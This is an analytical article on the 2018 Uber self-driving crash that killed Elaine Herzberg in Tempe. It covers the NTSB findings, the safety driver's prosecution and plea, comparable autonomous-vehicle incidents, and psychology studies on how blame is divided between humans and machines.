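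NTSB investigators accepted that a brief pause may be reasonable in a system still in development. They objected to combining it with a rule against hard braking in unavoidable crashes, because the combination removed protection the public would otherwise have had.

### The disabled Volvo safety systems

The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Both were real engineering problems, but the companies had solved them by the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash.

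Volvo simulated the crash with its systems switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle in 20 ways. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian system could avoid or soften a collision. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the crash, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

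The warning matters as much as the brakes in judging the safety driver. Uber's system alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact. A driver alerted 2.5 seconds before impact would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake fully in time to stop.

### What the driver was doing

While the car was in Uber's garage, Vasquez took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. The car then spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34 percent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened.

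In about the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted 5 seconds. Fortune (2018) reported a later estimate from Tempe police, who said she looked up half a second before impact. Even with one second left, she was too close to stop, however fast she reacted.

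Records from the video service Hulu show that her account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. According to Fortune, the police also noted that she seemed to smirk or laugh at points while looking down.

Vasquez told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green cites another explanation from her, that she was using the messaging app Slack to contact Uber's base for work.

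The streaming records cannot show that she was watching at any particular moment, and the camera could not film the phone's screen. But the records fit the pattern of her glances, and the NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her. If she was on Slack instead, she had a better reason to look down, but she still could not have seen Herzberg while doing so.

### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

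When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was still in a bend, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own side of the road. The board therefore focused on the moment the car entered the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car was then 243 feet from the point of impact, and Herzberg had just entered the left through lane.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.67 metres per second. Tempe police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on this road, or 9.02 metres per second squared. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

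19.67² ÷ (2 × 9.02) ≈ 21.4 metres

243 feet is about 74.1 metres, so the car could have travelled another 52.7 metres before the driver had to brake. At 19.67 metres per second, that left the driver about 2.7 seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

The NTSB gives a more cautious figure of 1.9 seconds. It does not show the calculation, but subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the 3.9 seconds before impact gives 1.8 seconds. This method understates the margin, because the car took 3.9 seconds to reach Herzberg with almost no braking and would have taken longer to cover the same distance while braking to a halt. Some caution is still sensible, since a driver needs a moment to press the brake pedal fully.

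By the simpler calculation, a driver who took two seconds to react and brake fully would have stopped about 13 metres short of Herzberg. Tempe police made a similar estimate, reported by the television station ABC10, that an attentive driver could have stopped 42 feet (12.8 metres) short. A driver who took three seconds would have hit her at roughly 24 mph instead of 39, unless the car's later arrival had given her time to walk clear.

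All of this assumes that the driver could see Herzberg. She appears in the dashcam footage only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found it much brighter than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test shows that darkness did not hide Herzberg, but it doesn't show how soon an unsuspecting driver would have noticed her, because the officer was moving slowly and knew what to look for.

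Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit her even if they had been watching. In Green's view, a person supervising a reliable automated car reacts more slowly than a person driving, and nobody would expect a pedestrian to walk into the car's path so far from a junction. Uber also expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. Any time spent waiting for the car to brake would have reduced the 2.7 seconds.

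These objections make the outcome less certain, but an attentive driver could probably still have prevented Herzberg's death. The board concluded that such a driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This conclusion is better supported than the police claim, reported by the Los Angeles Times, that the crash would not have happened without the distraction.

The driver could have done this only by watching the road without any prompt from the car. Earlier on the same trip, Vasquez took the wheel three seconds after an alert that the system was about to hand back control. She logged the event on the tablet and soon restarted automated driving. The alert before the crash came too late to help.

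### How Uber supervised its drivers

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had installed tablets that made logging easier, and it could run more cars with one person in each. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October.

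Without a second person in the car, the driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. A second person could also have spotted a hazard and, as the NTSB pointed out, reminded the driver of the job.

The change probably also made Uber's ban on phones harder to enforce. The company filmed its drivers but seldom checked the footage, and when it did, it was usually because someone had reported a possible violation. It encouraged drivers to report themselves and each other, but a driver working alone had no colleague in the car to notice a phone.

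Uber recorded only the phone violations it found, so it could not show investigators when it had checked for phone use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a test car. Since Uber checked so rarely, the true number of offenders may have been much higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

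Vasquez had good reason to know the rule. Uber covered it in her first weeks of training, and posters beside the drivers' lounge banned phones from the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* found no record that she had signed or received the phone policy itself, but she had signed a general agreement to follow the company's rules for drivers.

According to the same document, Uber's self-driving division had a technical team for system safety, but no formal safety plan and no manager for the safety of its road operations. Its head of operations took on that role without experience in safety management.

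By the night of the crash, Vasquez had completed the test loop 73 times in automated mode and spent 152 hours in cars that were driving themselves. The cars' record gave drivers little reason to expect a serious failure. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, which was more like the Tempe crash, a test car struck a bent post sticking into its lane.

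Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed Vasquez's behaviour to "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it seldom fails. He thought Uber's managers had also become complacent when they removed the second person because the tests were going well.

### The probable cause

On 19 November 2019, the NTSB ruled that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency. The board attributed all three failings to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's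 insufficient oversight of testing.

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized the company's failings more than this ranking suggests. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he opened the meeting by calling the actions of both the driver and the automated system "symptoms of a deeper problem", the safety culture at Uber.

Green finds it astonishing that the board explained at length why people are bad at monitoring reliable machines and then named the person doing the monitoring as the probable cause. The board's report does not define "probable cause", but Green suspects that transport investigators reserve the term for the last missed chance to prevent an accident and call anything earlier a contributing factor. That would explain the ranking but, as Green also notes, not fully justify it, because Herzberg had a late chance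 to avoid the crash too. An attentive driver could have saved her, but Volvo's brakes probably would have as well.

Arizona contributed to the crash by requiring very little of companies that tested self-driving cars. A company that tested with a person in the car did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. Uber therefore needed no state approval to switch off Volvo's emergency braking or to put one person in each car instead of two.

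## How responsibility came to rest on the driver

The NTSB attributed the Tempe crash to several parties, but only Rafaela Vasquez was convicted of a crime. She came to answer for the crash alone through a series of decisions by police, two county prosecutors, a grand jury and Uber over more than five years. Nobody ever ruled that she should, and several of the decisions look reasonable in isolation.

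### The first eleven days

On 19 March 2018, the day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Uber was probably not at fault, though she did not rule out charges against the driver. She had watched the videos from inside and outside the car. She said that Herzberg had come out of the shadows and that the collision would have been hard to avoid "in any kind of mode", whether a computer or a person was driving.

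That evening police gave reporters the driver's name. Fox News (2018) quoted a police spokesman as saying that Vasquez had cooperated and showed no sign of impairment, and that investigators had video of both her and the road. Within a day of the crash, the public knew the name and age of the person in the driver's seat, but not the names of the people who had written the braking rules or decided to put one operator in each car instead of two.

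Later that week police released footage from both cameras. The road clip made the street look much darker than it was, which supported Moir's view that nobody could have stopped. The cabin clip showed Vasquez looking down. Anyone could understand that without knowing how the car worked, but no camera could show the software discarding its record of Herzberg's movements. The cabin clip also left a stronger impression than it should have. Five years later, Fox News reported in *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* that it showed Vasquez looking down "at the moment of the crash", although the NTSB had found that she looked up about a second before.

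Uber meanwhile settled with Herzberg's family. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reports that on 29 March a lawyer for the family told Reuters the matter "has been resolved" but did not give the terms. A lawsuit would have let the family's lawyers demand internal documents and question Uber's managers under oath. Vasquez's lawyers later argued that Uber paid quickly to prevent this. They offered no direct evidence of that motive, and companies and grieving families both have ordinary reasons to avoid years of litigation. The settlement put the financial liability on Uber and left the criminal courts as the most likely place for a public hearing on who was responsible.

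### The decision not to charge Uber

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, would normally have decided whether to bring charges. It had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter dated 4 March 2019 that, after "a very thorough review of all the evidence presented", her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further explanation.

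Uber was no longer a possible defendant, so Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest. Polk therefore sent the case back to the county to consider other charges. She wrote that the collision video probably did not depict events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night".

Polk was right to distrust the video. But Uber was already out of the case, so the work she recommended could only strengthen or weaken a case against Vasquez. If the road was brighter than the video made it look, the crash was easier to avoid, and Moir's early reason for excusing everyone in the car no longer held.

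Polk cleared the company before the NTSB published its criticisms of it. The board adopted its final report in November 2019, more than eight months after Polk's letter. No prosecutor charged the company after the report came out either.

### The charge and the defence

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, and the charge became public on 15 September. She pleaded not guilty. In Arizona the offence requires criminal negligence. This means that the person failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, and that the failure was a "gross deviation" from what a reasonable person would do in the same situation.

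A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side before deciding whether there is enough evidence for a charge, so Arizona prosecutors have to tell it about any evidence that clearly favours the accused. Vasquez's lawyers, Marci Kratter and Albert Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the prosecutors had failed to do this, and asked the court to send the case back. The motion is one side's account, but much of it can be compared with the NTSB's findings.

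The main factual claim from Vasquez's lawyers is that she was looking down to follow work messages on Slack and only listening to a television programme over the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. They say drivers had to monitor these messages throughout a shift and risked a reprimand if they answered late. Vasquez had a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a shiny gold one. The lawyers say the cabin video shows her placing the black phone near her right knee, where she then kept looking, while police records show that the programme was streaming on the gold phone. After the crash she reached towards the passenger seat for the gold phone and made calls on it.

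If the lawyers identified the phones correctly, the police theory that Vasquez was watching a show is doubtful, but that doesn't establish that she was reading work messages. Both phones had Slack on them, and the lawyers believed that the software police used to extract the phones' data could not detect Slack messages, so they had no record of what she might have been reading. Vasquez had told the NTSB that she was attending to the car's tablet. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, while the motion states that Uber let drivers look away for up to five seconds at a time to do their tasks.

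According to the motion, the grand jurors never learned that Uber had recently removed the second operator. One juror asked about the tablet, which sat on a pivoting mount, and the police detective testifying said the mount pivoted to give access to a compartment. The lawyers say it pivoted so that a second operator in the passenger seat could use the tablet.

The lawyers also claim that Vasquez believed the Volvo's collision systems, including its automatic braking, were always on, when in fact they did not work while Uber's system was driving. They say that drivers once switched the systems off by hand before leaving the garage, but that after several minor accidents on the way out, Uber told them the systems would stay on full time. If this is true, Vasquez had reason to think that the car had a backup in case both she and Uber's software missed something.

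The motion's most easily checked complaint is about arithmetic. The detective assumed that an unsuspecting driver would have recognised Herzberg from 143 feet away, and told the grand jury that an average person could have stopped in that distance. He testified that he always used the slowest reaction time in the published range. His own report gave that range as 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, but the calculation behind his testimony used 0.5 seconds, which he had estimated from Vasquez's eye movements. At 43.5 mph, the car travelled 63.8 feet per second and needed 68.5 feet to brake to a halt. The two reaction times give these stopping distances:

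0.5 seconds: (0.5 × 63.8) + 68.5 ≈ 100 feet

1.25 seconds: (1.25 × 63.8) + 68.5 ≈ 148 feet

The police estimated that an attentive driver would have stopped about 42 feet short of Herzberg, but this assumes a faster reaction time than any in the published range. The detective had calculated that with a slower reaction time, the car would have hit her at 12 mph. According to the lawyers, he left that calculation out of his testimony.

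The discrepancy is serious, but it helps Vasquez less than her lawyers suggest. They point out that the grand jury had no evidence that a collision at 12 mph would have been fatal. But if Herzberg would have survived a collision at that speed, then she would have lived had Vasquez been paying attention. The lawyers also prefer the NTSB's distance of 243 feet to the detective's 143, but the longer distance gives an attentive driver about 2.7 seconds to react, which strengthens the prosecution's case.

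The lawyers make a stronger case about how likely a pedestrian was. The detective called the place a "high pedestrian area", relying on a count of 69 people between noon and midnight on a day in June 2018. Of these, 63 passed after 6:45 p.m., and a nearby venue had sold 1,418 tickets for a concert that night. On the night of the crash, it had sold 113. But the lawyers also wrote that Vasquez had driven the loop 73 times without meeting a jaywalker. She and her colleagues had told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers.

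Kratter and Morrison's central legal argument was that a reasonable person "in the same situation" as Vasquez meant another person monitoring a highly automated car, not a motorist driving an ordinary one. By the ordinary motorist's standard, someone who looks down for five seconds at 44 mph has obviously failed. But the NTSB had called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Kratter and Morrison reasoned that typical conduct cannot be a gross deviation.

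They were right about the comparison, since the legal test depends on the accused's actual situation. But their conclusion does not follow so easily, because even if most people's attention drifts when they monitor a reliable machine, most might not spend a third of a drive looking at the bottom of the console. A jury could have accepted the comparison and still convicted her.

### The guilty plea and the probation

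The case never reached a trial jury. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez, then 49, pleaded guilty to endangerment, a reduced charge, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). Judge David Garbarino accepted the agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

A person commits endangerment in Arizona by recklessly exposing someone else to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The prosecution does not have to prove that the conduct caused a death, so the plea avoided the dispute over reaction times, street lighting and Volvo's brakes. But by pleading guilty, the driver admitted to recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a risk, while the original charge alleged only negligence, which means failing to notice it.

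Vasquez pleaded guilty to what Arizona calls an undesignated felony. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, explains that a court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The *Sentencing Order* (2023) of the Superior Court of Arizona, Maricopa County, shows that she was sentenced on the day of her plea, so a full three-year probation term would have ended in late July 2026. The end of the term seems to have attracted no press coverage, and it is unclear whether the court reclassified the offence.

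### How the blame narrowed

According to Elish, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it. Several ordinary features of the Tempe investigation pushed blame towards Vasquez and would probably push it towards another safety driver in her place.

One reason responsibility came to rest on the driver was the kind of evidence available. Uber had pointed a camera at her for the whole shift, partly to supervise her. The footage recorded her lapses to the tenth of a second, but Uber's own lapses were largely omissions, such as not reviewing that footage or not writing a safety plan. To identify an omission, an investigator has to search company records and know what a well-run company would have done.

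Uber supplied much of the evidence about itself. The police treated its help as essential because its technology was new and proprietary. Kratter and Morrison say the detective who testified had spoken to Uber's senior managers but not its engineers. They also describe a recorded 48-minute call in which an Uber technical programme manager warned another detective that the company might not be forthcoming. The manager thought Vasquez bore some of the blame but feared she would take too much of it. The lawyers say the police wrote no report of the call and the grand jury never heard about it.

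These claims come from her defence and do not prove that Uber misled anyone. But police can depend on a company's explanations even when the company is honest. The legal scholar Helen Stamp, in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*, describes the same problem in regulation, where technology companies can more easily influence the agencies overseeing them because the companies know far more about their products.

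The phrase "probable cause" also created confusion. In criminal law it means enough evidence to justify a charge, but the NTSB does not use it to assign fault. A reader who saw that federal investigators had found the driver's conduct to be the probable cause, and then that a grand jury had charged her, could easily think the charge followed from the finding. *Back-Up Driver of Autonomous Vehicle Charged With Negligent Homicide of Pedestrian* (Brasuell, 2020) quotes a news report that the charge followed the board's investigation and its finding about the driver.

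Kratter and Morrison objected to equating the two meanings, but they wanted the grand jury to know about the rest of the report. The board had adopted 19 findings, many of them about Uber's failure to manage risks. The federal ban on using NTSB reports covers civil suits for damages, so it did not prevent a prosecutor from telling a grand jury about the findings. If the lawyers' account of the hearing is right, the grand jurors heard neither the board's one-sentence verdict on Vasquez, which the public heard, nor the findings that put it in context.

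Uber's rules also made it easier to treat a weakness of the whole test as one person's misconduct. A company can respond to automation complacency by changing the job, with shorter shifts, a second person or a system that detects when the driver looks away. It can also just ban phones and tell drivers to pay attention. The ban is sensible, but on its own it leaves the weakness in place, and when a driver's attention fails, the company can point to a broken rule.

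The manager who called the police said that he had emailed his superiors two years before the crash with ways to prevent inattention, and that they rejected his suggestions because of how they would look. He also said that Bosch, which made the steering system, had required an alert for drivers who took their hands off the wheel, and that Uber built this software and then removed it. No court tested these statements. If the defence is right about Slack, drivers had to keep up with messages on a phone they were not allowed to touch while in the car, and would have found it hard to follow both instructions and watch the road.

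### Whether Arizona could have prosecuted Uber

A prosecutor who charges a driver has to prove what one person did and how far it fell short of the legal standard, but to charge a company, the prosecutor must first decide whose conduct counts as the company's. Under Arizona's criminal code, a company can commit an offence if its directors or a senior manager engaged in the conduct, authorised it or "recklessly tolerated" it. A company can also commit an offence by failing to carry out a specific duty that the law imposes.

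Stamp (2024), in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argues that Uber should have been charged with negligent homicide because of its flawed technology and what she calls its non-existent safety culture. Legislators and courts in Arizona and other states have consistently supported criminal penalties for companies guilty of this offence, but she sees a widening gap between what the law allows and what prosecutors do when the defendant is a large technology company with a new product. Vasquez's plea ended the only proceedings in which a court might have considered Uber's part in the death.

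The idea that Uber could be criminally liable predates 2024. Law&Crime discussed it in 2018 and called it a drastic shift for a state that had eagerly welcomed self-driving companies.

The NTSB's findings about staffing, braking and supervision would provide much of the evidence for a criminal negligence case against the company, because they concern decisions and omissions by management. A manager can be criminally negligent without having recognised the danger, if failing to recognise it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. On causation, the company could hardly argue that a distracted driver was unforeseeable, because it had already caught other drivers breaking its phone rule.

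The case against prosecution is also strong. The legal scholar Phillip Morgan, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, thought it unlikely that anyone at Uber apart from the driver, including the designers and the rest of the testing team, had committed a crime. If he is right, a prosecutor would struggle to find a senior manager whose conduct amounted to the offence. Different people may have made the decisions about staffing, braking and supervision, each falling somewhat short. Their combined failings might have made the company dangerous even if no single manager was grossly negligent.

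Arizona's light regulation would have hindered a prosecution of Uber too, because the company had no specific legal duty to have a safety plan or a second operator. Uber's lawyers could have told a jury that it trained Vasquez, banned phones and had engineering reasons for turning off Volvo's systems. They could also have argued that an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, a point Vasquez's defence would also have had to answer.

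Stamp's claim that the law permitted a prosecution is more persuasive than any prediction that one would have succeeded. The evidence published by the end of 2019 was strong enough that a decision to charge only the driver needed an explanation. Polk may have had good reasons for finding no basis for a charge, but she did not give them in her letter, which she wrote before the board's findings were available.

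Uber also received some of the blame. The NTSB publicly criticised the company, and Uber withdrew more than 90 test cars from Arizona's roads. When Vasquez was charged, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Streetsblog (2020) that the charge "does not vindicate Uber in any way". The three-part test for a moral crumple zone gives different results for criminal and public blame. Vasquez had limited control over the risks, yet in the criminal courts she carried all the responsibility for a failure that Uber had helped to create, and her case brought no penalty for the company. Uber was much less shielded from public blame. Calling even the criminal case a moral crumple zone assumes that Vasquez received more blame than her conduct warranted, which someone who considers probation lenient for 11 minutes of looking away could dispute.

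### Other crashes with test staff involved

Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, who was blamed for failing to take control, a Waymo safety driver was blamed for taking control before a collision in October 2018. One of the company's minivans was driving itself in Mountain View, California, when a car on the left began to move into its lane. The safety driver switched to manual control and steered right, into the path of an overtaking motorcyclist, who was injured. The following month John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote that the company's simulation showed its software would have avoided the collision. He wrote that the system had been tracking the motorcycle and would have slowed down and made a smaller adjustment within the lane.

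The case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only partly. The driver was steering at the moment of impact, so control was limited mainly by time and by what a person can see at once. Waymo attributed the collision to the driver's decision, and its account protected the software's reputation. But Krafcik described the mistake as understandable and human and did not name the driver, so it is hard to say that the driver was blamed excessively. The case is more troubling as a precedent, because a company can always use its own model of the event to simulate what its software would have done, and a driver has no equivalent evidence. Safety drivers who expect that comparison may hesitate to take over when a test needs them to act promptly.

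Toyota handled its accident differently. On 26 August 2021 one of its automated shuttles hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. He was hurt and missed his event. The shuttle had stopped at a junction, and an operator on board had set it moving again with a joystick. Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, apologised in public the next day and said the accident showed that automated vehicles were far from ready for ordinary roads. The company suspended the shuttles, then resumed service with more staff to watch for pedestrians.

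Toyoda treated the accident as evidence about the technology and the way Toyota ran the service, when he could have said only that a person was controlling the vehicle. This drew attention towards the company, so on public blame the case fails the third part of the test. Legal blame could still have fallen on the operator, and if the operator alone faced a penalty for a collision that better staffing of the junction would have prevented, the case would look more like Vasquez's.

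When Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its safety monitors sat on the passenger side, without a steering wheel or pedals. They had less control than a conventional safety driver and would be obvious candidates for a moral crumple zone if anyone held them responsible for a crash. But after the crashes of 2025 and 2026, the public and the courts did not single out a monitor as the cause, as they had with Vasquez. Attention stayed on Tesla, partly because it asked the federal regulator to keep its descriptions of the crashes confidential.

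Remote operators, who assist or drive a vehicle over a data link, may be more exposed to blame. In July 2026, Walford reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had submitted four more crash reports to the regulator, one of them formally classified as a remote operator collision. That label may be accurate, but it omits why the car needed help, how much of the scene the operator could see, and whether the connection delayed the operator's commands. If people treat the label as the whole explanation, the operator could become a moral crumple zone without being near the car.

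Companies can also be right to blame a driver. In 2026 a photograph of a Waymo car parked in a Denver cycle lane drew angry comments online about self-driving cars. BGR's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Blocks A Bike Lane* reports Waymo's reply that the human driver, who was there while the system trained in the city, had chosen to park in the lane. If so, the public had blamed the machine for a human mistake, and the case is not a moral crumple zone because the driver had full control rather than limited control. The city planned to send the ticket to the car's registered owner.

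The clearest contrast with Tempe is the case of Avride, a robotaxi developer that supplies cars to Uber. Its cars had 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin between December 2025 and May 2026, all with a driver monitoring the system. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that federal investigators watched the footage and saw cars merging into other vehicles, failing to slow behind traffic and hitting stationary objects. The investigators wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" in the system's driving.

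The investigators treated the crashes as evidence about the software, though they could have asked why 16 drivers in a row had failed to intervene. It probably helped that only one crash allegedly caused an injury, and that was minor. A series of similar crashes also makes it harder to blame any one driver. The investigators' role mattered too, because they worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicles and can order recalls but cannot prosecute drivers. In Tempe, the decision lay with county prosecutors, who deal mostly with individuals and had video of the driver.

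## Whom people blame when a person and a machine share the driving

Elish's evidence about public blame comes mostly from headlines and official reports. Psychologists have since tested the idea with vignettes, which are short invented stories about a crash. Each participant reads one or a few randomly assigned versions, which differ in details such as whether a person or a computer was driving. If participants assign more blame in one version than in another, the detail that differed is the likely reason.

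### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad and Levine (2020) ran the best-known of these experiments, five studies of cars with two drivers. The primary driver controls the car, while the backup monitors and must correct any mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. A test car with a safety driver has a machine as the primary driver and a human as the backup, though the researchers' own example of this arrangement was Tesla's Autopilot.

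The car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the backup driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver is on course to hit the pedestrian and the backup driver does nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

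After a bad intervention, people blamed whoever had swerved. In the first study, with 786 Americans recruited online, a human backup who swerved got a blame score of 87 and a machine that swerved got 84. The primary drivers, who had done nothing wrong, scored below 20.

The results changed when both drivers erred. An earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings from the same study:

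| Primary driver | Backup | Blame for primary driver | Blame for backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |

In the last row, the human backup gets 15.5 points more blame than the machine that was driving. But a human gets just as much blame when backing up another human as when backing up a machine. The gap exists because people blame the machine about 10 points less when its backup is human. In the second study, the machine's blame score was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when it had a human backup.

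The gap shrank in later studies. It was about 17 points in each of the first two, which the researchers ran in 2017, before the Tempe crash. It was 11 points in the fourth, in which the vignette looked like a newspaper article, and 2.6 points in the fifth, which had a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The fourth and fifth used the same materials, so the drop between them probably reflects who took part. The 2.6-point gap is statistically reliable in such a large sample, but too small to suggest that the American public treats the two drivers very differently.

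The third study used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The 2018 version reported no reliable difference between human and machine when both erred. The 2020 version reported a reliable difference of 3.6 points, after the researchers dropped the data from participants who rated the car's programmer.

The design also leaves out an important possibility, that a safety driver may lack the time or awareness to act. Whenever the machine drives badly in the story, the human backup also fails to swerve when swerving would have saved the pedestrian, and participants had no reason to think that the person couldn't have done so.

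### Drivers who could hardly have reacted

In 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology studied whom people blame by giving 250 licensed drivers one of five stories each. In every story, Robyn's partly automated car has driven without trouble for a long time when it suddenly needs Robyn to take over. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. In one version, Robyn was paying attention. In the other four, Robyn had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by the car's entertainment system or by daydreaming.

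Participants rated the distracted Robyn 31 points less aware of the situation than the attentive one, and the less aware they thought Robyn was, the less able they thought Robyn was to take over. But they did not assign less responsibility to a driver they considered less able. They held the distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible than the attentive one, and whether Robyn had been using a screen or daydreaming made no significant difference. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. Many participants explained that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and knew that it needed supervision.

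The study had only about 50 people per story, so it could have missed a modest effect. Within its margin of error, a driver who seems 30 points less able to react could receive up to 7 points less blame. Some of the blame is easy to defend, because a driver who plays with a screen has caused their own inability to react. But nobody decides to let their mind wander, so blaming a daydreamer just as much is harder to defend.

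### The Tempe crash as a vignette

Psychologists at the University of Nevada, Reno, wrote a vignette based on the Tempe crash and tested it in spring 2020, before Vasquez was charged. In it, Kate, a 30-year-old test driver with good reviews and 10,000 miles of experience in self-driving cars, is looking at her phone when her car kills a pedestrian who is crossing illegally. They varied whether the company required her to watch the road at all times. In one version, the self-driving mode was off. They ran the experiment twice, with 310 and then 260 online participants, who rated responsibility from 0 to 100.

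| Version | Kate, first run | Company, first run | Kate, second run | Company, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving mode off | 74 | 40 | 65 | 34 |
| Constant oversight required | 74 | 52 | 60 | 59 |
| Oversight not required | 61 | 64 | 50 | 57 |

In the first run, people held Kate as responsible for looking at her phone while supervising the car as for doing so while driving it herself. In the second, they held her and the company equally responsible when she had to supervise. The on-screen sliders started at 50 in the first run and at 0 in the second, which may be why Kate's ratings were lower the second time, but this can't explain why the company's rating rose in the version closest to the Tempe crash. The researchers could not say which result was more reliable. They write in their summary that people held the driver most responsible whatever the oversight rule, which is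 a stronger claim than these figures support.

Participants also said who should face criminal responsibility, and they could choose both Kate and the company's chief executive. When the company required oversight, 56 percent chose Kate and 33 percent chose the chief executive in the first run. In the second run, 58 percent chose Kate and 55 percent chose the chief executive. Many people wanted the chief executive held criminally responsible even though the vignette included almost nothing against the company. It didn't mention disabled brakes or the removal of a second operator from the car, for example. In the real case, prosecutors charged only the driver.

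### When people blame the machine or its maker

People are not generally lenient towards machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read six stories about a mistake by a lone driver, and those who read that the driver was a machine assigned more blame than those who read that it was a human. Awad and Levine's second study found no difference in blame between a human and a machine driving alone. Neither study found the leniency that machines received when they shared the driving with a person.

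Blame also moves towards companies and governments when the person has no driving to do. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* asked 396 people how much they blamed the user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government for a collision with a pedestrian. When the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a great deal on the manufacturer and the government.

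*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) challenges Awad and Levine most directly. In its first two studies, participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third, blaming either party more meant blaming the other less. If that is right, a machine that has clearly done wrong can protect the person beside it from some of the blame, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone. Meier and colleagues limit their conclusion to machines that people see as autonomous actors, and people may not see every test car that way.

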